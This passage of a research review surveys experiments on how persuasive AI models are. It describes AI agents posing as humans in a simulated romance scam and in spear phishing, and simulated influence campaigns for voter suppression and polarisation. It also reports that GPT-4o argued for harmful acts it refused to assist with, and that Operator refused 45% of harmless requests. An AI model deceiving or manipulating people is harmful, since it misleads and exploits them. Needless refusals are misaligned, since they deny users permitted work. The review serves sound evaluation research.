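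Some of the most striking figures don't isolate the effect of personal data. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi and colleagues (2024) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates gave one side the opponent's answers to a demographic survey. Dalmiere and colleagues quote the later published version's finding that GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human without it. This comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so the data may account for only part of the difference. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The 2024 version had 150 debates in each of these two conditions, enough to detect a fairly large benefit but not one as small as 0.43 points.

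An agent that searches for information about someone could still gain much more than these studies suggest, because a survey profile contains so little. A man's age, location and politics don't help much in choosing an argument about teachers' pay. His old posts might reveal that his sister teaches physics, or which kind of argument has changed his mind before. The Zurich system read up to 100 posts and comments per user, but it reduced them to five traits of the kind a survey asks about. Its small gain from profiles is therefore consistent with the 0.43 points, but it isn't evidence about what a model could do with the full history.

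In many studies, the model also gets the most useful personal information, people's reasons for their view, without any profile. People who post on r/ChangeMyView give their reasons, and Costello and colleagues asked participants to explain theirs before the model replied. Once a model has those reasons, knowing a person's age or ethnicity may add little. People also reveal more as a conversation goes on. An agent that sends an unsolicited email has none of this information, so looking up the recipient could make a bigger difference to the email than to a chat.

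This is more worrying because Costello and colleagues found that a single message could persuade people without a dialogue, although the model could tailor it to reasons they had just written down. If an agent could find those reasons in someone's old posts, it might be able to do much the same with one email. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this, and people who have just explained their beliefs to a researcher are probably more willing to read a long reply than people checking their inbox.

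Personal details may also affect what people do more than what they think. The clearest case is spear phishing, fraud by emails tailored to particular recipients. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had an AI system gather public information about participants and write emails to them. Participants clicked the links about as often as those in emails by human experts, and far more often than those in generic phishing emails. Mentioning a familiar project or employer makes an email look genuine, and the recipient can click without changing any opinion, so a study of attitudes towards public policy would miss this effect.

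In the phishing study, no group received emails written by the same model without the gathered information. The advantage of the model's emails over the generic ones may therefore come partly from its fluent writing and partly from the personal details. It is quite possible that personal data adds little to a political chat and a lot to a fraudulent email, but the phishing result alone isn't enough to measure how much it adds to the email.

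An agent could also use personal data to choose its targets, then send them all the same message. In the debates that Moore and colleagues ran with GPT-5, nearly half the people moved almost twice as far as the overall average. An agent that could identify such people in advance would nearly double its average effect without writing a better argument. Whether a model can identify them from their posts is unknown. Studies that assign targets at random can't measure the benefit of choosing them, however much personal data the model gets.

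### Several models behind one message

Dividing the work among several model calls has stronger experimental support, but only for one method, selecting replies with a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that this made Llama models clearly more persuasive but helped commercial models much less. The Zurich system also chose among candidate replies, but it used an ordinary language model to judge them. Every version of the system did this, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

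More elaborate systems give each model call a different job. *Persuasion Games with Large Language Models* (Ramani, V and colleagues, 2024) describes sales agents for banking, insurance and investment. One model talked to the customer. Others classified the customer's emotions and objections, suggested a strategy, retrieved product information and checked the reply against that information before the customer saw it. The customers were 25 characters played by language models, mostly GPT-4o.

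The researchers report a 71% positive shift in the simulated customers' views of the products, or 56% when they gave the customers a particular emotion, such as feeling cheated. But the customers rarely bought anything. Of the 75 conversations without an added emotion, 4% ended in a purchase and 47% ended with the customer needing more details. The system often failed to provide enough information, even with a model assigned to retrieve it.

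Ramani and colleagues report no comparison with a single agent in their results section, although their abstract claims that cooperation made the model significantly more persuasive, and Dalmiere and colleagues describe the system as far better than single-agent designs. Ramani and colleagues switched off individual helper models in some randomly chosen conversations, which could have shown what each one contributed, but they don't report those results separately. The customers were also simulated, so the 71% is best read as an early demonstration that such a system can run, using models that are now two years old.

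People may also react differently when they can see several agents. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents, keeping the arguments the same in each case. People changed their opinions more and felt more pressure to agree with several agents than with one. Going from three agents to five brought no further gain, and with five, more participants rejected the arguments and moved away from the agents' position.

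The estimates are rough, with only 94 participants across three group sizes, and the benefit may depend on what the extra agents do. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested an agent that acted as a second listener alongside the human participant. People rated the persuader as more persuasive when this listener appeared to be won over than when it held out. But neither condition's ratings differed significantly from the control's, and they measured how persuasive the persuader seemed, which may not match how far people's opinions moved.

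## Longer conversations, voice and requests for money

Most of the experiments described so far took place in writing, lasted less than 15 minutes and measured opinions. An agent could write to the same person for weeks, talk to them on the phone or ask them for money. A developer who applies a chatbot's persuasion rating to that agent assumes that short written chats predict how persuasive it will be in these situations.

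### One message or a conversation

Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis compared how persuasive models and people are, and checked whether it mattered if the persuader sent one message or held a conversation. It found models and people equally persuasive overall. Across 17,422 participants, the average advantage of models was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. About 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the near-zero average probably covers some set-ups in which models beat people and others in which they lost.

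When analyzed alone, the format made no significant difference. Compared with people, models did only 0.05 worse in single messages than in conversations. When the researchers also accounted for the model and the topic, the gap grew to 0.49, which is large. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates six quantities from 12 results.

The estimated effect of the format also depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model tested with both single messages and conversations. All the GPT-3 tests used single messages, and all the Claude tests used conversations. The estimate therefore has to come from comparing four GPT-4 results, two from political debates and two from health stories, after a correction for topic that comes from GPT-3.

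Hölbling and colleagues compared models with people, so even a reliable estimate would show whether conversation increases a model's lead over a human persuader, not whether it makes the model more persuasive. If conversation made two evenly matched persuaders twice as effective, g would stay at zero, even though their audiences would change their minds twice as much.

The 41% advantage of GPT-4o's conversations over its own 200-word texts is more useful here because it compares the model with itself. But a nine-minute conversation contains far more than 200 words, so some of the gain may come from the extra material. However, Costello and colleagues found that models still reduced conspiracy beliefs when their replies were half as long. Nobody seems to have established how much of the benefit comes from the back-and-forth itself.

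The same format can also have very different effects in different countries. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for election candidates and found a shift of 3.9 points in the United States and about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Americans may have held firmer views of their candidates. A developer who tested only in the United States would have underestimated the effect in the other two countries by more than half.

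### AI against champion debaters

The British contest between AI and skilled human persuaders, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran in 2025 and 2026, shows how much one feature of a chat can matter. Three of its four experiments measured opinions, in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a human without being told which, and rated the policy again. A typical chat had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

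All the human persuaders except the random online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

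| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, read its prompt and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

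No individual did as well as the AI either. In the first two experiments, the AI's average effect was 13.9 points, and the highest estimate for any one person was 9.9. The statistical method pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the about 16 expected by chance.

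OpenAI's 2023 scale gives a conversation with a randomly assigned person as an example of Medium persuasion. The AI models in this contest were more than two and a half times as persuasive as the random online workers. This doesn't put them at High, because an effect on one person in a chat is weak evidence of influence over a whole country. But "about as persuasive as typical human writing" no longer describes what leading models can do in a chat.

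The AI's lead depended on speed and length, however. Its messages averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about 95 seconds to write. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the fast one (6.4 and 6.5), so fewer turns can't explain the loss.

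The chat window may also have limited the humans. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker answering emails can do.

An agent that sends text messages or emails will often be limited like the slowed AI, because few people will read six unsolicited messages of 300 words each. A rating from a fast chat could therefore overstate the effect of each contact. But the agent might still match a champion debater, and it could write to thousands of people at once.

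### Speech

A model that speaks aloud can't deliver words much faster than a person can. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The conversations averaged 1,310 words, counting both speakers. At 294 words per reply, the AI in the text contest would have written about 1,760 words by itself in a typical chat.

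The topic was whether feminism has gone too far. The 616 participants answered on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), before and after. The researchers randomly assigned them to four conditions and did not ask the model to persuade anyone in any condition.

| Condition | What happened | Shift compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | GPT-4o maintained that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
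| "Too far" | GPT-4o maintained that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| Non-directive | GPT-4o had no instruction to take a side | −0.37 |
| Control | Participants recorded their own views, with no AI | Not applicable |

All three shifts were statistically significant, and they equal about 10, 4 and 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest is similar to the shifts leading models produce in text, but Frantzi and colleagues had no text group, so their experiment can't show whether speech makes a model more or less persuasive. Comparing it with text studies on other topics wouldn't show this either.

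The non-directive condition is the most relevant to agents with everyday tasks. GPT-4o moved people towards "not far enough" although nobody had told it what to argue. Frantzi and colleagues think the model has a built-in leaning on this subject. The control group is a weak comparison because its members only made a short recording. Ten minutes talking about feminism with anyone might have moved people in the same direction, and some may have given the answer they thought more acceptable. If the leaning is real, a persuasion test that always instructs the model to persuade will miss influence that occurs without that instruction.

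GPT-4o was also much better at arguing one side than the other. When it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed the reasons given by 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued the opposite, it addressed the reasons given by only 25% of those who disagreed, and it changed the subject far more often. Good arguments for that side may be scarcer, or the model's training may have steered it away from arguing that side. In either case, a rating based on one side of an issue could be wrong for the other.

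Participants rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive in all three conditions, even though its effect on their opinions varied. It flattered them or avoided challenging them in at least 87% of conversations in every condition. They gave it higher ratings when it did this, but the behaviour had no detectable link with opinion change. So asking users of a voice agent whether they found it persuasive is a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

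OpenAI based its Low rating for GPT-4o's voice on a comparison with human speakers. Frantzi and colleagues didn't test human speakers, so their results don't contradict the rating. But they found that the same model, speaking, moved opinions on feminism by almost a tenth of the scale, which is a reason not to read Low as "hardly any effect".

### Signatures and donations

Opinion tests would be enough for a rating if they predicted what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) tested this with real petitions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The models tried to persuade people to sign petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation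 behind the petition.

The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. In the first experiment, the share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among those who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, it was 19.7 points higher. People in the first experiment could also give the organisation some of their study bonus, which was between 50p and £4. The conversation raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p.

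The researchers then compared versions of the persuader. The first experiment had 15 versions, five models with three types of prompt each, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. If opinions predicted actions, the versions that raised support for a petition most should also have raised signing most. The correlation between the two increases was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none.

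These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on so few versions. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to see. A moderate link between opinions and actions remains possible.

The results for one prompt, which tells the model to supply facts about the issue, are more convincing. It is among the best prompts for changing opinions, and it was again in both petition experiments. But it did no better than other prompts at getting signatures in the first experiment, and it did worst of all eight strategies in the second, so someone who picked the strongest prompt from an opinion test would have ended up with the weakest one for signatures. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign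 did better than supplying facts (21.2 points), as did leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6). A prompt that let the model choose among all the strategies did best.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition before, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. Facts can persuade a sceptic, but a supporter who hasn't signed yet needs a push. An agent that can look people up could therefore have a large effect without changing any opinions, by finding existing supporters and asking them to act.

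The last of the experiments with expert persuaders measured donations directly. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The experiment included 2,888 people, some of them in a control group who had a non-political chat.

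People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

The opinion results were a correct guide to whether AI would beat the canvassers, but not to how much. The AI's effect was slightly less than twice the canvassers' on opinions and more than three times theirs on donations. This is a single comparison between two kinds of persuader, and the AI's instructions changed between the experiments. The models had a prompt about supplying information when the aim was to change opinions, but Claude's prompt for raising money was about the concrete results of each donation, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments. The researchers therefore chose the donation prompt using evidence about behaviour,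 which an opinion test wouldn't have given them.

AI's effect on donations also depended on the request. Models that mainly asked for a signature raised gifts by about 8p, while a model with a prompt designed for fundraising raised them by about 21p. The comparison is rough because the bonuses and charities differed, but a developer who wants to know whether an agent can extract money should still test it by having it ask for money.

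The AI outperformed the canvassers, but it might not do so on the street, because canvassers normally speak to people and here they had to type. The stakes were also low, since participants had just received the £1 from the researchers, so the result is little evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

### After the chat, and a week of messages

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to the AI or a human persuader. Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their chat, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much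 they gave.

An agent can write to the same person again, so it doesn't have to rely on the lasting effect of one conversation. The researchers say it is still an open question whether repeated conversations maintain that effect or add to it. Later conversations may add little, but regular contact could build a kind of trust that a single chat can't.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the stage of a romance scam in which a criminal befriends someone online, before steering them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One partner was a person from the lead author's university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summaries.

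Each morning, the agent's scaffold gave the model a persona, a plan for the day, summaries of previous days and the last 20 messages. It broke replies into short bursts and added typos and delays. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers, the agent could also write first. After a long silence, a model judged whether the participant would welcome a new message, and the agent sent one if so.

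On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the participants, 46% installed it for the agent and 18% for the human. They also reported significantly more trust in the agent (p = 0.007), which one called "a very good listener", and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages.

The trust result is fairly strong for such a small study, but the compliance result is weaker than it looks. About ten people complied with the agent and four with the human. Because everyone interacted with both partners, this gap would be significant on a standard test for paired answers only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may simply have found the productivity app more useful.

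The human partners did this as part of their regular work and lacked a scammer's experience and motives. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would probably do better. The researchers also told participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study doesn't show whether a stranger would keep replying to the agent.

Still, the agent's attention and warmth are more likely to explain its success than the amount of information it gave. Its instructions called for messages of 10 to 30 words, and its replies often took minutes to arrive, so it can't have overwhelmed people with facts. Attention and warmth played a much smaller part in the political chats, where the amount of information best explained the AI's lead. A model's score in a policy debate may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can befriend someone.

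The study can't show how much the scaffold contributed, because nobody talked to the same models without it. Memory and the ability to start conversations must have helped, because a partner who forgot the previous days' conversations would have been hard to trust.

### Debt collection by phone

In a large field test, human callers did better than AI callers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer finance company that phones borrowers who miss a payment. Some of its callers are human and some are AI systems that can understand speech and reply, and both try to get the borrower to promise to pay.

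The company leaves nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the AI and passes larger ones to human callers by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above this limit should be very similar, so Choi and colleagues compared them. After about a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers. After a year, the gap was still around 5 points.

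The company also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. Human callers called half of the borrowers from the start. The AI called the other half until the fifth day, when it was 12 points behind, and human callers then took over. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but hardly closed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A test that stopped after the first call would not have measured this lasting effect.

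Human callers phoned each borrower nearly one more time per day than the AI did, which could account for part of their success. To remove this advantage, Choi and colleagues looked only at the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a person, and 18 points less likely to pay the same day. Those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. The researchers suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed of breaking it.

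This AI was much older than the models in the other experiments. Its upgrades, made around 2021, mainly improved its ability to recognise and understand speech. The most successful one raised collections by 3 points over the first five days. A current voice model would presumably handle a difficult conversation far better. But if the main problem is that people don't feel they owe a machine anything, better conversation will only partly solve it, unless borrowers take the machine for a person.

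An earlier study of loan sales, which Choi and colleagues summarise, supports this concern. Luo and colleagues (2019) found that AI callers could sell loan renewals as well as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by 80% if they began by disclosing that they were AI. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, in which people changed their beliefs despite knowing that an AI was trying to persuade them. The results may differ because agreeing to a loan or keeping a promise depends more on trust in the other party than accepting an argument does, since an argument can be equally good whoever makes it.

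Participants in the donation experiment didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and those in the romance-scam study believed they were talking to a human. Both results therefore apply most directly to agents that hide that they are AIs. An agent that says it is an AI might raise much less money, but neither study tested one.

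## Influence campaigns run by agents, and whether refusals hold

Multiplying the number of people an agent reaches by its average effect on each gives only a rough idea of its total influence, because many people ignore a message from a stranger. A better estimate counts only those who engage:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × average effect per person

In an invented example, a campaigner writes messages with a chatbot and sends them by hand to 1,000 people. Of these, 10% reply, and the conversations that follow shift opinions by an average of 5 points, for a total of 500 points (1,000 × 0.10 × 5). An agent built on the same model then finds and writes to 50,000 people. It chooses them less carefully, so only 2% reply, but each conversation has the same average effect, for a total of 5,000 points (50,000 × 0.02 × 5). The agent has ten times the chatbot's total influence,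 although a study comparing the average effect of their conversations would find no difference.

If the platform blocks nine out of ten of the agent's messages, only 5,000 people receive one, and the total falls back to 500. The agent's advantage therefore depends on whether it can find people, keep its accounts open and recover when something goes wrong. Most persuasion studies can't measure any of this, because they use paid participants.

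The formula treats its three factors as independent, but they probably aren't. People who answer a stranger's message may be easier to persuade than average, or may already agree. The number of accounts can also change the effect per person. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, people changed their opinions more when several agents argued with them than when one did.

### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

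In April 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether a model can run an influence operation from start to finish, which requires abilities that chat studies leave out. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to manipulate public opinion or a political outcome, for example through fake personas or fabricated content. The test appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to partners but not on its public chat service.

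The model works inside a scaffold with simulated social media tools, where simulated moderators and opponents obstruct it. In one scenario, a user tells the model to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate through astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people). In the other, the user tells it to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture.

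Each scenario has 70 success criteria, and the score is the average share that the model meets. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives two examples of criteria: posting at realistic times for the place where a persona supposedly lives, and revising content in response to engagement data. The company ran each scenario nine times, three at each of three levels of resistance from the platform.

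Anthropic measured ability separately from refusals by using "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. The table combines results from the two cards.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
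| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |

With only nine runs per scenario, small differences mean little. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.7 in one scenario and worse in the other, so neither is clearly better. Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview by 13 to 14 points in both scenarios, which is harder to attribute to chance.

That lead came almost entirely from how Opus 4.8 responded to obstacles such as account suspensions. It recovered from errors better and kept going for longer. Anthropic found a negligible difference in content quality and in how well it carried out the basic tasks.

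This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent can get better at running a campaign while its messages stay about the same. If the content was no better, a chat study might have given Opus 4.8 and its predecessors the same persuasion rating. In terms of the formula, Opus 4.8 would have reached more people with messages that were no more effective. But Anthropic assessed content quality inside the simulation and didn't measure whether the messages changed anyone's mind, so people might have found one model's posts more convincing than another's.

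The simulation also can't measure total influence. Meeting a criterion means the model did something a competent operator would do, but a competent campaign can still persuade nobody. A campaign can also meet most of the criteria and fail because of one it missed, for instance if the platform removes all its accounts on the first day. Chat studies measure the effect on people who have already engaged, whereas Anthropic's test measures whether a model can keep a campaign running. Nobody has published a test that measures both in the same agent.

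### What "substantial human direction" rules out

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. The model couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself, coordinate content delivery, or carry out social engineering at scale. Outside evaluators got consistent results. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.8, but wrote that this model needed direction for "many" steps rather than "most".

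This result offers limited reassurance, because someone who wants to run an influence operation usually has people to help, and an agent that can't work alone may still allow five of them to do the work of fifty. Anthropic designed the test to find out whether a model would meaningfully help a malicious actor, which a model could do without being fully autonomous. To measure that help directly, researchers could give the same task to teams with and without the agent and compare how much each team achieved.

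The company's public summary could also mislead readers in the other direction. Anthropic wrote in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 "completed more than half the tasks". The figures in the system cards are shares of success criteria met, so neither model completed half of its campaigns. Even when applied to criteria, the claim is correct only for the average of the two scenarios, about 51% for Mythos Preview and 52% for Opus 4.7. Both models were below half in the polarisation scenario.

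By contrast, the versions with full safety training scored near 0%, because they generally refused from the start. Any danger from the released models therefore depends on whether they also refuse in less obvious cases.

### A harder test and an inconclusive result

By July 2026 Anthropic had rebuilt the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a campaign that lasts several simulated weeks on several platforms. The model has to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts. It can read replies to its posts, and the person directing it may change the campaign's objective halfway through. Higher difficulty levels involve more personas, more platforms or a longer campaign.

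Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score, out of 32 points, at the hardest level. All the models were again helpful-only versions.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

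These scores can't be compared with the earlier percentages, but Opus 4.8 was tested on both versions, so we can compare which aim it did better at in each. In the old version it did much better at voter suppression than at polarisation, and in the new one it did slightly better at polarisation. The scenarios had the same aims both times, so the change must come from the environment, the scoring or the number of runs. A campaign score depends on the test conditions at least as much as a chat score does.

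Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was still well below the ability needed to run an operation autonomously. That may be right, but a score of 26 out of 32 (81%) doesn't make it obvious. Anthropic doesn't give a pass mark alongside the results, so readers can't tell how far short the model fell.

Less than six weeks later, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, reported that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test's targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores had become too high to distinguish between strong models.

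Both are equally good reasons not to conclude either that Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold or that it didn't. In July, Anthropic used a lower score on its influence test as reassurance, though the simulated targets were no more realistic then. If a high score is weak evidence about real campaigns because the targets aren't human, a low score is weak evidence too.

Refusals matter more when the results on ability are inconclusive, and the evidence on Mythos 5.1's refusals is mixed. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that the model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't check. But it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

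### Operator's refusals beside GPT-4o's

Developers train models to refuse requests mainly by using examples from conversations. An agent might apply that training less reliably when it is looking at a web page and deciding where to click. OpenAI is one of the few developers to have published refusal rates for an agent next to those of its base model. The table shows how often the agent, Operator, and the then-latest version of GPT-4o responded as OpenAI wanted.

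| Test | Operator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 100% | 100% |
| Standard harmless requests: no refusal | 55% | 90% |
| Harder harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 92% | 80% |
| Human testers' attempts to defeat safeguards: no unsafe answer | 100% | 97% |
| Illicit activities as an agent: no unsafe response | 97% | Not applicable |
| Searching for sensitive personal data: no unsafe response | 100% | Not applicable |

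On harmful requests of the kind people send to ChatGPT, Operator did at least as well as GPT-4o. This is evidence that turning a model into an agent doesn't always weaken its refusals. But Operator also refused 45% of the harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had designed Operator to be especially cautious for its first release.

Part of Operator's advantage on the harder requests may therefore come from refusing more of everything, rather than from recognising harm more accurately. Few people want an assistant that refuses nearly half of the harmless requests in a test, so a developer has a strong commercial reason to make it refuse less later, and the 92% might not hold after that change. Although Operator did better than GPT-4o on average, it did worse on requests for sexually exploitative content, at 70% compared with 77%.

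Operator refused most of the tasks that only an agent can carry out, scoring 97% in OpenAI's own test. There is no figure for GPT-4o on these tasks, so it is unknown whether refusals became stronger or weaker once the model could act. None of OpenAI's listed categories is specifically about political manipulation. The closest is extremist propaganda, on which both systems scored 100% in the standard set.

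Another safeguard, "watch mode", probably did more to limit mass persuasion. On sensitive websites, including email services, it paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI introduced it to catch mistakes, such as sharing private information by accident, but it also stopped people from leaving Operator to write to strangers overnight. That limited the number of people reached, the first factor in the formula. An always-on agent, such as one of OpenAI's dots, can't depend on a person watching it all the time.

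### Refusing to help, but agreeing to persuade

A model can refuse to help with a crime and still agree to persuade someone else to commit it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark that measures models' attempts to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. The project came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and several universities.

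The researchers told each model to persuade a user of a statement. Another language model, GPT-4o, played the user, who disagreed with the statement. A third model read the conversation and judged whether each message attempted to persuade. The 600 statements covered six categories, from harmless facts and opinions ("Cake is better than pie") through controversial topics and conspiracy theories to acts that almost everyone considers wrong, such as abducting people for ransom.

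Unlike some other persuasion tests, this design doesn't require anyone to read arguments for a terrible act, and its result doesn't depend on how realistically a simulated person changes their mind. But it can't show whether the arguments would persuade anyone.

Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements, but their first messages differed greatly when they were asked to promote the most harmful acts, such as trafficking and torture. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were among the models that refused nearly all of these requests. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases, and GPT-4o in 59%.

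The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same 100 harmful topics as requests for direct help, changing each statement that the user should do something into a question about how to do it. GPT-4o refused all 100. It evidently classed the acts as harmful when asked for help with them, but it often wrote arguments for them when told to persuade.

The exact figure of 59 is uncertain. When Kowal and colleagues repeated the test with other models as the judge or the user, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 74%. Three researchers also labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the original judge matched their majority label on 84% of the sample and on 77% of the messages about the most harmful topics. The judge couldn't reliably distinguish strong attempts from weak ones, so both count equally. Even the lowest of these rates is far from zero, and the contrast with direct help is unlikely to be an artefact.

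The finding matters for Operator because OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's perfect score on OpenAI's standard refusal test didn't mean it would refuse to argue for violence. The two results may come from different versions of the model, but one version could produce both, since the tests used different kinds of request. It is unknown whether Operator had the same gap, though its extra caution might have closed it. OpenAI's later switch from GPT-4o to o3 may also have made the agent safer in this respect, since o3 was much more reluctant to argue for violence when tested.

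Refusals can also change quickly within one model family. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary of the project by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), reports that they told Google about the most extreme results. The latest version of Gemini 2.5 was then more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than the earlier versions they had tested. Those earlier versions must have been much more willing than the Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main comparison, because its rate of 30% can't fall by 50 points. Encouragingly, the change suggests that developers can fix the problem once they look for it. It also means that a refusal rate may be out of date within months, even if the product keeps its name.

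The test gives models no tools and usually lasts three rounds. In longer conversations, the models tried to persuade less often, as they drifted off topic or began to agree with the user. An agent may not drift like this if its scaffold keeps restating the goal. The agent in the romance-scam experiment, for example, received a new plan every morning.

### Claude in conversation and in action

Anthropic's cards let readers compare how one model responds to harmful requests in several settings. Each percentage in the table is the share of cases in which the model refused or otherwise responded appropriately.

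| Setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests about elections | 100% | 100% |
| Election conversations with several turns | 90% | 91% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks | 81.7% | 93.75% |
| Influence campaigns run as an agent | Refused | Refused |

The models refused the campaigns in the last row almost without exception but did less well in conversation, so refusals did not simply become weaker as models moved from talking to acting. An earlier pair of models had the same pattern. Anthropic reported appropriate responses in 90% of simulated influence conversations for Sonnet 4.6 and 94% for Opus 4.7, although its latest models refused nearly every autonomous task.

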